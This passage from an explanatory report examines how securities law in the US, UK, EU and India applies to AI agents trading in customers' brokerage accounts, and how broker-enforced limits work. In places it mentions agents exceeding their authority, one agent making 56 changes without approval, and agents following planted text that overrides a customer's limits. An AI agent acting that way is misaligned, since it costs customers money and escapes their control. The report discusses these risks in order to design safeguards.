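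The rule makes an exception for time and price. If a customer orders a definite amount of a specified security, the broker may choose when to trade and at what price without written authority. For retail customers, this permission ends at the close of the business day on which they give it, unless they have signed an instruction extending it. The exception covers "Buy 20 shares of Ford today, when the price looks good," but not "Buy 20 shares of a good car maker," because the broker would have to choose the company.

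A broker with enough discretion over a customer's account counts as an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act covers firms that give advice about securities for pay, but exempts a broker whose advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and earns it no special compensation. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC said that unlimited discretion fails the "solely incidental" test. It accepted some limited kinds, including discretion to trade a type of security within specific parameters the customer sets. A broker whose agent is restricted to five named chip makers and $300 a week might therefore qualify for the exemption. But the SEC had temporary or limited discretion in mind, and an agent that picks its own trades every day for years fits that description less well.

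The exemption's condition about compensation could matter too. Robinhood charges for usage of its stronger models. If those charges pay for software, the exemption may still apply, but a regulator could argue that they pay for advice.

Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction or an investment strategy to a retail customer. The broker must then act in the customer's best interest, take reasonable care over the recommendation, and disclose and manage its conflicts of interest. The rule doesn't apply to trades that customers choose without a recommendation.

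These rules all govern what a firm does for a customer. With an outside agent, the customer lets another company's software decide, and the broker receives what looks like the customer's own order. The table shows where each degree of authority would probably fall. The last column assumes regulators would attribute an in-app agent's choices to the broker, which none has confirmed.

| Degree | Outside agent | In-app agent |
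|---|---|---|
| Per-trade approval | The broker executes the customer's order | No discretion, but the proposal may be a recommendation |
| Conditional automation | The broker executes the customer's order | No discretion if the rule fixes the trade |
| Pre-approved strategy parameters | The broker executes an order that the customer's software chose | Discretion that needs written authority, possibly limited enough for the adviser exemption |
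| Full delegation | The broker executes an order that the customer's software chose | Unlimited discretion, which would normally make the firm an investment adviser |

Rule 3260 would be awkward to apply to software. It requires customers to give discretion to a named individual, which a language model is not, and the firm's duty to approve every discretionary order is suited to the pace of human trading. Suppose 2,000 customers, about 1% of those with Robinhood agents, had in-app agents that each made ten discretionary trades a day. At 30 seconds per order, approving them would take about 167 hours of work a day. A broker that had to follow the rule literally would probably register as an adviser instead, as robo-advisers do.

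Lawyers haven't settled whether an agent gives investment advice, which lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, call the threshold question. If it does, the next question is whether the adviser is the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. The Husch Blackwell lawyers expect that the SEC may answer case by case through enforcement, and that the courts could take years to review the results.

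In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment advice do not have to register as advisers. An AI agent that reads one customer's holdings and chooses trades to suit them provides something close to the personal service that the court contrasted with publishing, which weakens any argument the AI company bases on the case. The company can also argue that it sells general-purpose software and that the customer supplies the strategy. That argument is much stronger when the customer has written a fixed rule than when the customer has typed "make this grow".

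The definition of a broker is also unsettled. Husch Blackwell's lawyers find the question hardest when a firm both offers software and creates the route by which the software's orders reach the market.

Another difficulty is intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order intending to cancel it before it trades, usually to mislead other traders about demand. An agent that places and cancels orders in search of a better price could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. The Husch Blackwell lawyers point out that many fraud and manipulation rules assume a person with a state of mind, and that US regulators have not explained how those rules apply to an autonomous agent.

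### How far Robinhood's disclaimer reaches

Robinhood tells customers in its public disclosures, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". It says that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents, and that customers are responsible for making sure an agent works as intended. The Husch Blackwell lawyers think the wording may make the customer responsible for an agent's civil, regulatory or criminal violations. Regulators can still pursue either the broker or the customer, however their contract divides the cost of a violation.

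Robinhood's position is fairly strong when the customer uses an outside agent. The customer chose the model, wrote the instruction in another company's application, and decided whether to require approval. If the agent sends an order to sell all of a holding when the customer wanted to sell half, Robinhood can't tell, because it can't read the conversation.

Even then, the disclaimer covers only the agent's decisions. Robinhood remains responsible for its own part of the trade, such as seeking the best available terms and running the checks required of brokers before an order reaches the market. If a fault in Robinhood's server let an agent trade outside its dedicated account, the customer's complaint would concern Robinhood's software rather than the agent's judgement.

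A broker also can't remove its regulatory duties by contract, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that makes a customer waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or FINRA's rules. This protection is limited, because the SEC did not intend Regulation Best Interest to give customers a new right to sue. A customer would normally claim negligence or breach of contract and cite the rule violation as evidence. Brokers' agreements usually send such claims to FINRA arbitration, where arbitrators seldom have to explain their awards, so early disputes over agents may do little to clarify the law.

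Offering a connection might create some responsibility. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, and a co-author ask whether a firm that supports a particular AI tool implies that it approves of it, and whether the firm should test how well it performs. Robinhood presumably states that it doesn't recommend agents so that customers won't infer its approval.

The disclaimer is weaker for the in-app agent. At the end of October, a month after the in-app launch, the disclosures still described the product as a way to connect a "third-party AI agent", although the same page advertised "Robinhood Agents" that customers could set up in a few taps. Robinhood could argue that the description still fits because the model belongs to another company. But Robinhood built the agent, selects the models on offer, supplies the tools and decides the default settings, so it can hardly claim to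 have no control over it.

In-app agents may also make recommendations on Robinhood's behalf. In 2001, FINRA's predecessor told brokers that a search tool letting customers sort stocks by their own criteria would not usually make a recommendation, but a tool that took in a customer's goal, finances and risk tolerance and then displayed specific securities to buy or sell would make one. An in-app agent that has read the customer's holdings and proposes $100 of Nvidia looks much more like the second tool, even if the customer has to approve the purchase.

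Robinhood's best reply is that the customer writes the strategy and the agent only applies it. That argument works when the strategy is a fixed rule, but it becomes less convincing as the customer leaves more decisions to the agent.

A small Canadian case supports the same conclusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. The case shows that a company may gain little by treating its own software as a separate party. However, the decision does not bind US courts or arbitrators, and a wrong statement about a refund policy is easier to judge than a poor trade.

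The broker's income from trading could also strengthen a customer's claim against it. Carolan warns that a firm with per-transaction fees has an incentive to support an agent that trades around the clock. Robinhood has a similar incentive because it receives payments for routing orders to other firms. If its own agent traded too often, a customer could argue that Robinhood had failed to manage this conflict of interest.

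### The House letter and the regulators' response

Seven Democrats in the House of Representatives put many of these questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on 23 June. In their letter (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026), they argue that brokers' disclaimers create uncertainty about who is legally responsible, and ask for answers to 13 questions by 31 July.

Two questions are about whether the SEC consulted brokers and AI companies about the launches and whether it gave any formal approval or guidance. Two cover safeguards, such as limits on funding and order size, approval procedures, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. Four are about responsibility: what AI developers are liable for, whether using an outside agent changes the broker's duties, when an agent or its developer must register, and whether they must act in the customer's best interest. Another four cover whether the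 models can comply with securities law, the sale of customers' data, herding, and agents that act on false or planted information. The last is whether the SEC has enough power or needs new legislation.

The question that matters most to customers is whether using an outside agent changes the broker's duties. If it doesn't, Robinhood keeps every duty it has towards a customer who taps "buy" in the app, though its disclaimer can still leave trading losses with the customer. Even then, Regulation Best Interest requires little of a broker that has made no recommendation.

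The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which it withdrew in 2025. News outlets do not appear to have reported a reply from Atkins, though he may have replied privately. The lawmakers belonged to the minority party, so they could not compel him to answer.

The SEC announced its priorities for inspecting firms on 23 October. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, SEC examiners will check whether firms' controls match what they tell investors and whether algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles. That test would suit an in-app agent that counts as giving advice, but it would have little effect on an outside agent whose maker the SEC doesn't regulate.

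FINRA addresses agents more directly in *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. It warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, misuse sensitive data, or lack the knowledge a specialised task needs. Badly designed rewards could also steer an agent towards decisions that hurt investors, and long chains of reasoning make its decisions hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms track what agents do, restrict their actions and decide where a person should step in.

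These are suggestions, and FINRA addresses them mainly to firms that use AI in their own business. They apply naturally to Robinhood's in-app agent, but it is less clear what a broker should do about a customer's own agent running on another company's computers.

FINRA calls its rules technologically neutral, meaning that firms have the same duties whatever tool they use. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, repeated in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". India, by contrast, has separate rules for retail trading algorithms. FINRA's approach keeps existing protections in place, but it doesn't specify how a broker should apply a rule about named individuals to a language model. FINRA released the 2026 report on 9 December 2025, according to Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber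 Risk Management And Governance* (2026), and the 2027 edition did not appear to be out by the end of November.

FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025) also warns investors about auto-trading firms that no securities regulator oversees. In auto-trading, a third party sends instructions directly to an investor's brokerage account for immediate execution. Registered advisers may offer this service but must put the client's interests first. FINRA has seen an increase in unregistered services that advertise AI, promise returns above 10% a month and sometimes ask for the customer's brokerage password.

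The definition, read literally, could cover an outside agent running on ChatGPT or Claude, but the warning describes businesses that sell trading decisions, usually for a monthly or quarterly fee. The closest match would be a seller of ready-made agents that have their own strategy and that customers connect to a broker. A working connection to a well-known broker does not show that the seller has registered with anyone. Customers can look up the seller in BrokerCheck, FINRA's free database, and should never hand over a password.

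### The United Kingdom

In the UK, a business that exercises discretion in managing another person's investments generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Our approach to Agentic AI*, guidance the FCA published on 24 November 2026, covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

A regulated firm stays responsible for following the rules whether it builds an AI system or buys one, according to The Paypers. It must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks the system creates and how to control them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the firm's senior managers must also take reasonable steps to understand those risks, and that the FCA can fine firms, ban individuals or prosecute. A British broker with an in-app agent would therefore struggle to avoid responsibility by stating that it doesn't supervise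 or audit the agent.

The guidance also covers customers' own agents. The Paypers reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider what liabilities they take on by accepting an agent's instructions, though the FCA leaves the division of those liabilities open.

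British brokers must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid foreseeable harm to retail customers and support their financial objectives. It is foreseeable that an agent will misread a vague instruction, so a customer could argue that a broker should have required approval before an agent sold a whole portfolio, even if the broker did not provide the agent. Carolan expects the duty to make agent trading more complicated for British firms than for American ones.

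Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that a company needs authorisation if its product includes regulated services, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in the same week. Unlike the American version, the UK version can't read users' bank balances or investment holdings to give personal financial guidance. Meta says it will connect Muse to UK banks only after obtaining any licences it needs.

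The FCA's separate guidance for consumers mentions approving each transaction and letting an agent act within preset limits as ways to grant authority, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). These correspond to per-trade approval and pre-approved strategy parameters. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) also reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits. None of this is a ruling that limits alone make an agent safe or lawful.

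Consumers should also check what protection they have, if any. The Financial Ombudsman Service can order an authorised firm to compensate a customer, but it generally can't hear a complaint about an AI company that the FCA has not authorised. Tools that give only general information currently fall outside regulation. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October that this boundary may eventually have to move, but he left the decision to Parliament.

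### The European Union

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only passes orders along. The law defines portfolio management as managing a client's investments under a mandate that gives the firm discretion.

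An agent can meet one definition without the other. A rule that buys $100 of Nvidia at $150 starts the order without a person, so it arguably involves algorithmic trading, but it gives nobody discretion. Under per-trade approval, the customer decides on every order, so neither definition normally applies. However, a firm whose own agent proposes trades may be giving investment advice. A firm that runs an agent under pre-approved strategy parameters or full delegation would probably meet both.

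The duties fall on investment firms. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its systems, have effective risk controls and notify its regulator. A firm that manages portfolios must find out about the client's knowledge, finances, objectives and tolerance for risk before it chooses suitable investments. An instruction such as "Make this grow" would not give it enough information. People who trade only their own money generally need no licence unless they use techniques such as high-frequency trading. A customer who connects an outside agent therefore does not normally become a regulated firm.

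Responsibility is hard to assign when a broker carries out the decisions of an agent it doesn't run. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, treats copy trading as portfolio management if the firm automatically repeats another trader's decisions in the client's account and the client takes no action on each trade. An outside agent also sends decisions that the client doesn't confirm, but the client controls the agent, whereas in copy trading the firm arranges the link to someone else's decisions. eToro's plan to let investors copy each other's agents is therefore closer to portfolio management than a connection to the client's own agent is.

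### A dispute over "reduce my risk"

Suppose a US customer has $20,000 of shares, bought for $14,000 less than a year ago, in an account where an AI agent trades. The customer types "reduce my risk", expecting the agent to sell about half, but it sells everything. In the 24% federal tax bracket, the customer owes $1,440 in tax on the $6,000 gain.

The instruction doesn't show who is right. Selling everything reduces risk, but so would selling the most volatile stock or moving some of the money into bonds. A careful human adviser would have asked how much risk the customer wanted to keep and mentioned the tax before selling.

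The customer's loss is also smaller than the tax bill. If selling half the shares would have been correct, the mistake affects only the other half, which had a gain of $3,000 and tax of $720. The customer would have owed tax on that gain eventually. If they had waited for the 15% long-term rate and sold at the same price, they would have owed $450, so the mistake cost them $270 in extra tax. Price changes may matter more. If the shares rise 10% before the customer buys them back, the customer has missed a further $1,000 on that half. If they fall 10%, the customer has saved $1,000 and may have no loss to claim.

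**Per-trade approval.** The customer's claim is weakest if the screen listed every sale and the customer confirmed them all, because the broker can answer that it followed a clear order. If the agent is built into the broker's app, the customer could still argue that the broker recommended the sales without taking reasonable care about the tax. The claim is much stronger if the screen said "trim positions" while the pending orders sold everything, and it would be against whichever company produced the screen.

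**Conditional automation.** Someone had to turn "reduce my risk" into a rule before the sale. If the customer approved a plan to sell every share after a 5% fall, the customer answers for the result. If the customer approved selling half and the broker's system sold everything, the broker executed the plan incorrectly, and this is probably the customer's clearest claim in any of these cases. If the customer's AI application stored the rule and misread it, the broker can argue in its defense that it received valid orders.

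The outcome of this dispute depends mostly on the limits the customer set in advance. Suppose the customer had required the agent to keep at least 40% of the account in shares. If the broker had agreed to enforce that limit and failed, the customer can claim against the broker, even if the agent came from outside the broker. If the limit was only in the prompt, the broker never knew about it. If the customer had capped purchases but not sales, the agent stayed within its authority by selling, and the customer can only argue that its judgement was poor.

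A customer who gives an outside agent full authority has little to complain about to the broker, because the agent had permission to sell anything. With an in-app agent, full authority strengthens the customer's case. A broker that exercised unlimited discretion was probably acting as an investment adviser, and an adviser has to understand a client's circumstances before it acts. The customer would therefore have a good argument based on the broker's duties, even though the wording of the instruction would be little help.

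Claims against the model maker are difficult at every degree of authority. A customer who brings an outside agent has a contract with the AI company, but consumer terms for AI products typically disclaim accuracy and cap liability at a small amount, such as $100 or recent subscription fees. US courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. If a court decided that the company had acted as an unregistered adviser, the customer could seek to cancel the contract and recover the fees. Under Supreme Court precedent, however, the Advisers Act gives clients no right to sue for trading losses.

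With an in-app agent, the customer would normally claim against the broker, which could then try to recover the money from the model company under the contract between them. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but do not compensate purely financial losses such as trading losses.

### The records that would settle it

| Record | What it would show | Who has it when the agent is an outside one |
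|---|---|---|
| The customer's exact words and the agent's replies | Whether the customer named a target or the agent asked for one | AI company and customer |
| Approval settings and limits at the time of the sale | What the agent had authority to do | Broker, or the AI application if the limits were in the prompt |
| Model version and the data it read | Whether the agent knew the purchase prices and dates | AI company |
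| The preview and any confirmation | What the customer agreed to | Whichever company displayed the screen |
| Orders and fills, with times | What the broker received and did | Broker |

For an in-app agent, the broker could keep all of these records. FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. With an outside agent, the broker has the orders and the AI company has the conversation, so neither has all the evidence. Carolan describes a "know your agent" framework from a paper that the FCA's head of innovation co-wrote. Under it, firms would establish in advance whom an agent acts for, what it may do, how the customer documented that authority, what records exist and who is liable.

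US brokers must keep a record of each order for at least three years and mark the orders in which they exercised discretion. An order from an outside agent would presumably not be marked, since the broker treats it as the customer's own. The broker also has no general duty to obtain the customer's conversation with another company's model.

If a customer asked the agent afterwards why it sold everything, the model would write a new explanation from whatever text it still had, and that explanation might not match the process that led to the sale. The original conversation is better evidence, but customers can usually delete it. A customer who intends to complain should first save the whole conversation, including the model's name and any record of the tools it used, because the broker's records would show only that an authorised agent had sent valid orders to sell.

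## How pre-approved strategy parameters work

In the "reduce my risk" dispute, if the broker had agreed to keep at least 40% of the account in shares, it would have stopped the agent partway through its sales. Pre-approved strategy parameters combine an aim with limits like this one, so the customer knows what the agent can't do but not which trades it will make.

### What a customer can approve in advance

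| Parameter | Example | Harm it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | 20 large companies | Purchases of obscure stocks, including ones that planted text promotes | Bad purchases from the list, or listed stocks that fall together |
| Order types | Limit orders only | Trades at a price far from the one the agent saw | Orders that never fill, including urgent sales |
| Order size | $500 | One badly misread amount | Many small orders |
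| Position size | 15% of the account | Dependence on one company | Holdings in several similar companies |
| Trades per day | Five | Runaway repetition | A few large trades |
| Turnover | The value of the account once a month | Trading costs | Losses on investments the agent simply holds |
| Borrowing | None | Debts to the broker after a loss | Leverage inside some funds and options |
| Loss limit | 2% a day | Further trading on a bad day | Sudden price jumps, and small losses repeated daily |
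| Hours | Regular market hours | Trades when few others are buying or selling | News that arrives while the agent can't act |
| Expiry | 90 days | Instructions that outlive their purpose | Everything before that date, and whatever the agent still holds after it |
| Return to the customer | Any order above $300 | Large decisions the customer would want to make | Smaller orders that add up to the same decision |

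Some limits can block trades the customer would want. If a cap of five trades a day counts sales as well as purchases, an agent that buys five times in the morning can't sell in the afternoon. The broker could count only purchases, but then the agent could sell everything at once. Separate limits for buying and selling solve both problems, as long as the customer can still sell by hand.

A holding can also outgrow its 15% cap without a trade. Suppose the agent buys $1,500 of one stock in a $10,000 account, and the stock doubles while everything else stays flat. The position is now $3,000 out of $11,500, or 26%. A check on new orders prevents the agent from buying more but doesn't make it sell. The customer therefore has to decide whether 15% is the most the agent may buy or the most it may hold.

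The last row of the table works best with a condition that software can test, such as an order above a certain size or a company the account has never owned. An instruction like "Ask me if you're unsure" is much weaker, because a model that is confidently wrong won't ask. The customer also needs to decide what happens if they don't answer. Cancelling the order is usually safer for a purchase, but it may not be for a sale meant to stop a loss.

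### Limits in the prompt and limits at the broker

A customer could type all these limits into the prompt, but the model might misread them or follow planted text that contradicts them. The AI application may also drop an early instruction when it shortens a long conversation. Limits on totals are especially likely to fail because, to stay below $2,500 a day, the model needs a correct record of every order, including those it sent in other conversations.

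The crypto exchange Coinbase warns customers that its servers don't enforce spending limits given as instructions to an agent. It lets agents pay for market data in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and suggests a prompt that includes "Spend no more than 1 USDC total". The server cap it describes is 5 USDC per payment, though other account controls may apply. An agent that lost track of the budget could spend 100 USDC in 20 payments without exceeding that cap.

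Behaviour also differs between AI applications. When Coinbase tested orders through Claude and ChatGPT, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT created the order in a single turn. A customer who counted on seeing each order first would have had that protection only in Claude. Weaker models sometimes chose the wrong trading pair, but Coinbase doesn't report error rates.

A hard limit avoids these problems only if the agent can't change it. An agent connected to Coinbase can read its spending limits but can't raise them. Circle, the company behind USDC, emails the customer a code to confirm a change to the limits on an agent's wallet. That works unless the agent can read the customer's email.

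### An order on its way through the broker's checks

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into an agent's account. The customer approves 20 large companies and limits the agent to $500 per order, five trades a day, and 15% of the account in any one position. The agent can't borrow, and it must stop trading if the account loses 2% in a day. By 11 a.m. the agent has traded three times. The account is still worth $10,000, including $1,200 of Nvidia and $4,000 in cash. The agent then sends an order to buy another $500 of Nvidia. The broker's software could check the order as follows.

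1. It matches the connection to the account and confirms that the customer hasn't withdrawn the agent's permission to trade.
2. It finds Nvidia on the list of permitted companies and confirms that the customer allows this type of order.
3. It values the order at $500, exactly the cap. If the agent had asked for a number of shares instead, the software would have had to estimate the value from a recent price, and a market order could still fill above the estimate.
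4. It counts the day's trades, including open orders. This would be the fourth of five.
5. It adds the order to the existing holding. The total would be $1,700, which exceeds the $1,500 cap, so the software rejects the order and tells the agent why.

An order that passed would also have to clear the checks on cash, the day's losses, trading hours and expiry. After the rejection, the agent can still buy $300 of Nvidia or up to $500 of another company on the list without asking the customer.

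The software also has to count each order toward the limit as soon as it accepts the order. Suppose the agent sends two $300 orders for Nvidia at the same moment. If the software counts only completed purchases, each order appears to bring the holding to exactly $1,500, so both pass and the holding ends up at $1,800.

A similar problem arises when limits change while an order is waiting. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority. If the agent gets permission for an order under version 41 and the limits then tighten, the last gateway before the broker rejects the order because version 42 now applies. The agent must then request permission again under the new limits.

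Shajari's system can also reduce an agent's authority automatically. After a severe market disruption, for example, it could lower the position limits or require a person to approve each order. It can later restore that authority, but only up to the ceiling the customer set. Shajari tested the system with a simulated broker. The tests show the software can reject outdated orders, but they don't show whether customers would lose less money.

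### What the $10,000 account can still lose

An agent that stays within every limit can still trade heavily. Five $500 trades a day add up to $52,500 over a month of 21 trading days, or 5.25 times the value of the $10,000 account. If each trade costs 0.1% of its value, the customer pays $52.50 a month, or $630 over a year of 252 trading days. That is 6.3% of the original $10,000, before any investment gains or losses. A turnover cap of $10,000 a month would reduce the monthly cost to $10.

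The position cap forces some variety. The agent would need to buy shares in at least seven companies to invest the whole account, since six positions of $1,500 use only $9,000. But if all seven make chips, one piece of bad news could affect them all.

The daily loss stop is harder to define than it looks. A stop that counts only losses from completed sales will never trigger if the agent keeps every holding that falls. A stop that counts changes in the account's value will trigger, but the customer still has to choose what the stop should do. If it only blocks new purchases, the existing holdings can keep losing money. If it sells them, it may do so at the bottom of a short-lived crash, as many stop orders did in 2010 and 2015.

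A daily stop also resets each morning. An account that lost exactly 2% on each of 21 trading days would shrink from $10,000 to

$10,000 × 0.98²¹ ≈ $6,540

and the customer would have lost 35% in a month without a single day over the limit. A limit on drawdown, the fall from the account's highest value, would catch this. Set at 10%, it would trigger on the sixth day.

#### Losses in a price gap

The stop can't work at a price where nobody trades. Suppose the agent holds $1,500 of shares in a company that announces, after the market closes, that it has lost its largest customer. If the shares open 40% lower the next morning, the holding has lost $600, three times the $200 daily stop. The agent broke no limit, and no broker could have sold the shares at a price between the close and the open.

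If *V* is the value of a holding before the jump and *f* is the fraction by which its price falls, the loss across *n* holdings is

*V*₁ × *f*₁ + *V*₂ × *f*₂ + … + *V*ₙ × *f*ₙ

If the agent holds five other $1,500 positions and each opens 5% lower, they lose another $375. The total loss is then $975, almost five times the daily stop.

A customer can use the same formula to choose a position cap. To lose no more than $200 when one stock falls 40%, the customer should hold at most $200 ÷ 0.4 = $500 of it, or 5% of the account. If all holdings might fall 10% together, the agent should invest no more than $2,000 in total. Few customers would want to leave $8,000 in cash, so most should treat a 2% stop as a rule for when the agent stops trading rather than as a maximum daily loss.

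### Coinbase's and Bitpanda's limits

Coinbase offers only some of these limits. When it opened its service for outside agents in June, it let customers confine an agent to a separate portfolio and promised limits on trade size "soon". Customers can now set a maximum for each order and another for all orders over a rolling 24 hours. For the $10,000 account, these could be $500 and $2,500.

Coinbase checks every new or edited order on its own servers and refuses any that would exceed a limit. When it does, it tells the agent how much of the limit remains. It also refuses any order it can't value. A limit of zero pauses the agent's orders, but the agent can always cancel an open order. If the customer sets no limits, the agent's orders have no cap.

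Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a market order can cost more than the limit. For purchases, the agent can avoid this by stating the amount to spend instead of the quantity to buy. The limits do not apply to closing a position, to profit-taking and stop-loss exits attached to an order, or to conversions and transfers between the customer's own portfolios. Exempting exits makes sense because a spending cap shouldn't stop a customer from selling a falling investment, but it means that a customer worried about an agent selling too much can't rely on these limits.

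The separate portfolio covers only ordinary crypto trading. Customers can trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, only in their default portfolio for US derivatives. An agent that trades futures therefore can't be kept to the separate portfolio, even though these are some of the riskiest trades.

Bitpanda, an Austrian investment platform, limits daily trading volume instead. According to Bitpanda's *MCP Server*, the customer can set separate daily limits for purchases and sales. If each limit is €100, the agent can trade up to €200 a day. Bitpanda attaches the limits to the API key, the code that identifies the agent's connection, and enforces them even if the agent receives a malicious prompt.

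The limits on a key can't be changed once they are set. The agent can't raise them later, even if it reads planted text telling it to, but nobody can correct a mistake either. A customer who enters €10,000 instead of €100 has to create a new key and should delete the old one.

The agent can set these limits itself, using the same permission that lets it trade. Bitpanda therefore says the agent should clearly state the limits and currency before it sets them. Until someone sets them, these hard limits depend on the agent following an instruction. Customers would be safer setting and checking the limits before giving the agent any other task.

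Bitpanda's limits also reset daily, whereas Coinbase's rolling limits cover the previous 24 hours. With a daily purchase limit of €2,500, an agent could buy €2,500 just before the reset and €2,500 just after it, spending €5,000 within minutes. A rolling limit would block the second purchase. Bitpanda also limits how quickly agents can send requests to Fusion, its other trading service, to interrupt runaway loops.

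Neither company's documentation describes a position cap, a limit on the number of trades or a daily loss stop. An agent spending $2,500 a day could put the whole $10,000 account into one coin in four days.

Bitpanda (2026) tells customers that any action by an assistant requires their approval. Customers can approve a single order or consent in advance to later ones, so an agent with advance consent may trade without asking each time.

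### The market access rule

US regulators required automatic checks on orders long before there were AI agents. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. Some brokers had been letting clients send orders to exchanges in the broker's name that bypassed the broker's controls, so a faulty program could flood the market with orders before the broker noticed.

Under the rule, a broker with access to an exchange or similar trading system must block orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds it set in advance. It must also reject orders that look wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. These controls must generally be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a client can't switch them off. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

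An August 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, shows why the position of a check matters. A mistake in a software update activated old code, which sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC, in its first case under the rule, found that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the market, such as one comparing them with the orders customers had placed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

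Customers' limits could be checked the same way, before each order reaches the market and outside the control of the software that sends it. But the market access rule's thresholds are meant to protect brokers and markets from losses they can't absorb, so they don't enforce a customer's own limits. If a customer with $10,000 wants to spend no more than $500 on an order, the rule doesn't require the broker to know that, and an order for $2,000 would be too small to look like an error. The rule also applies to the firm with market access, which may not be the broker whose app the customer uses.

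### Approval by an exchange, and India's rules

The customer approves what the agent may do with the money. The broker approves the connection and decides which limits it will enforce. An exchange can approve the trading program, mainly to protect the market and make orders traceable. US exchanges do not approve each retail customer's strategy, but India's rules for retail trading algorithms center on exchange approval.

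The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, set out the rules in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). A broker needs an exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers, and again for any change to it. Every order carries an identifier from the exchange. If an algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use a kill switch to stop orders with that identifier.

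SEBI also makes the broker responsible for outside suppliers. A company that provides an algorithm through the broker's connection acts as the broker's legal agent, and the broker alone handles customers' complaints. Robinhood takes nearly the opposite position in its disclaimer for outside AI agents.

#### Disclosed and undisclosed logic

SEBI calls an algorithm a white box if users can see its logic and reproduce it. "Buy ₹10,000 of this fund if it closes 3% lower" would qualify. Exchanges may fast-track registration for some types of algorithm, such as white boxes. An algorithm whose logic users can't see or reproduce is a black box, and its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and write a new report.

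The circular doesn't mention language models. If a company sells an agent that chooses trades within a customer's limits, the agent looks most like a black box, because the customer can't reproduce its choices even with the same data. But it's unclear what would count as a change in logic. A new version of the model probably would, and a lesson the agent stores in its memory might. Read literally, SEBI's rule could have required a new registration for each of the 56 changes that the agent in Zhang's experiment made without approval.

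Customers also can't tell from registration whether a strategy suits them, because an exchange can test how an algorithm sends orders without knowing anything about the people who will use it.

#### Customers who write their own algorithms

Investors in India who program their own algorithms need to register only those that run above 10 orders a second, according to the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE)'s *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). They may share a registered algorithm with close family. Outside suppliers must register every strategy, whatever its speed, according to the Indian broker Zerodha's *NSE’s new algo trading circular* (2025).

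This threshold does more to protect the exchange from a flood of orders than to protect the customer from losses. An algorithm sending 10 orders a second could send 225,000 in an Indian trading day of six and a quarter hours. The agent in the $10,000 example sends five orders and could still lose $600 overnight.

NSE still treats every order from a customer's own program as an algorithmic order, and those below the threshold carry a standard tag. The customer is responsible for profits and losses, and the broker for risk checks. NSE bars algorithms from using market orders, so some of their sell orders may go unfilled in a crash.

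These rules don't fit an agent run through ChatGPT or Claude well. SEBI's exemption is for investors who use programming knowledge, and NSE requires them to run the program themselves from a fixed internet address. A customer who types English into a chat application may do neither. If the AI company counted as the supplier instead, it would have to join an exchange's approved list and run its strategies on the broker's servers.

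Requiring suppliers' strategies to run on the broker's servers gives the broker more control. Mint's *Why are brokerages struggling to implement algo trading for retail investors?* reports that brokers must check orders before they reach the market and keep complete logs, which would supply some of the evidence missing in disputes over outside agents. The rules may also favour brokers' own products. Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* reports that brokers are competing to develop algorithms for customers who would rather not use an outside supplier.

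#### The rules in late 2026

SEBI first planned to apply the framework from August 2025, but brokers and suppliers asked for more time. SEBI (2025) then set a series of deadlines. From 5 January 2026, brokers that missed them could not sign up new retail clients for this kind of trading. The full framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

SEBI chairman Tuhin Kanta Pandey said on 14 November that the regulator would soon issue separate AI guidelines that include human oversight of critical decisions, according to Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026). If every order counts as a critical decision, Indian customers could use AI agents only if they approved each trade. An agent could still choose trades within preset limits if the critical decision is setting those limits.

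## The case for pre-approved parameters and the objections to it

If SEBI decides that setting an agent's limits counts as the critical human decision, it will have accepted the main argument for pre-approved strategy parameters. That argument has four premises.

1. Customers can judge a strategy's limits better than a long stream of single trades.
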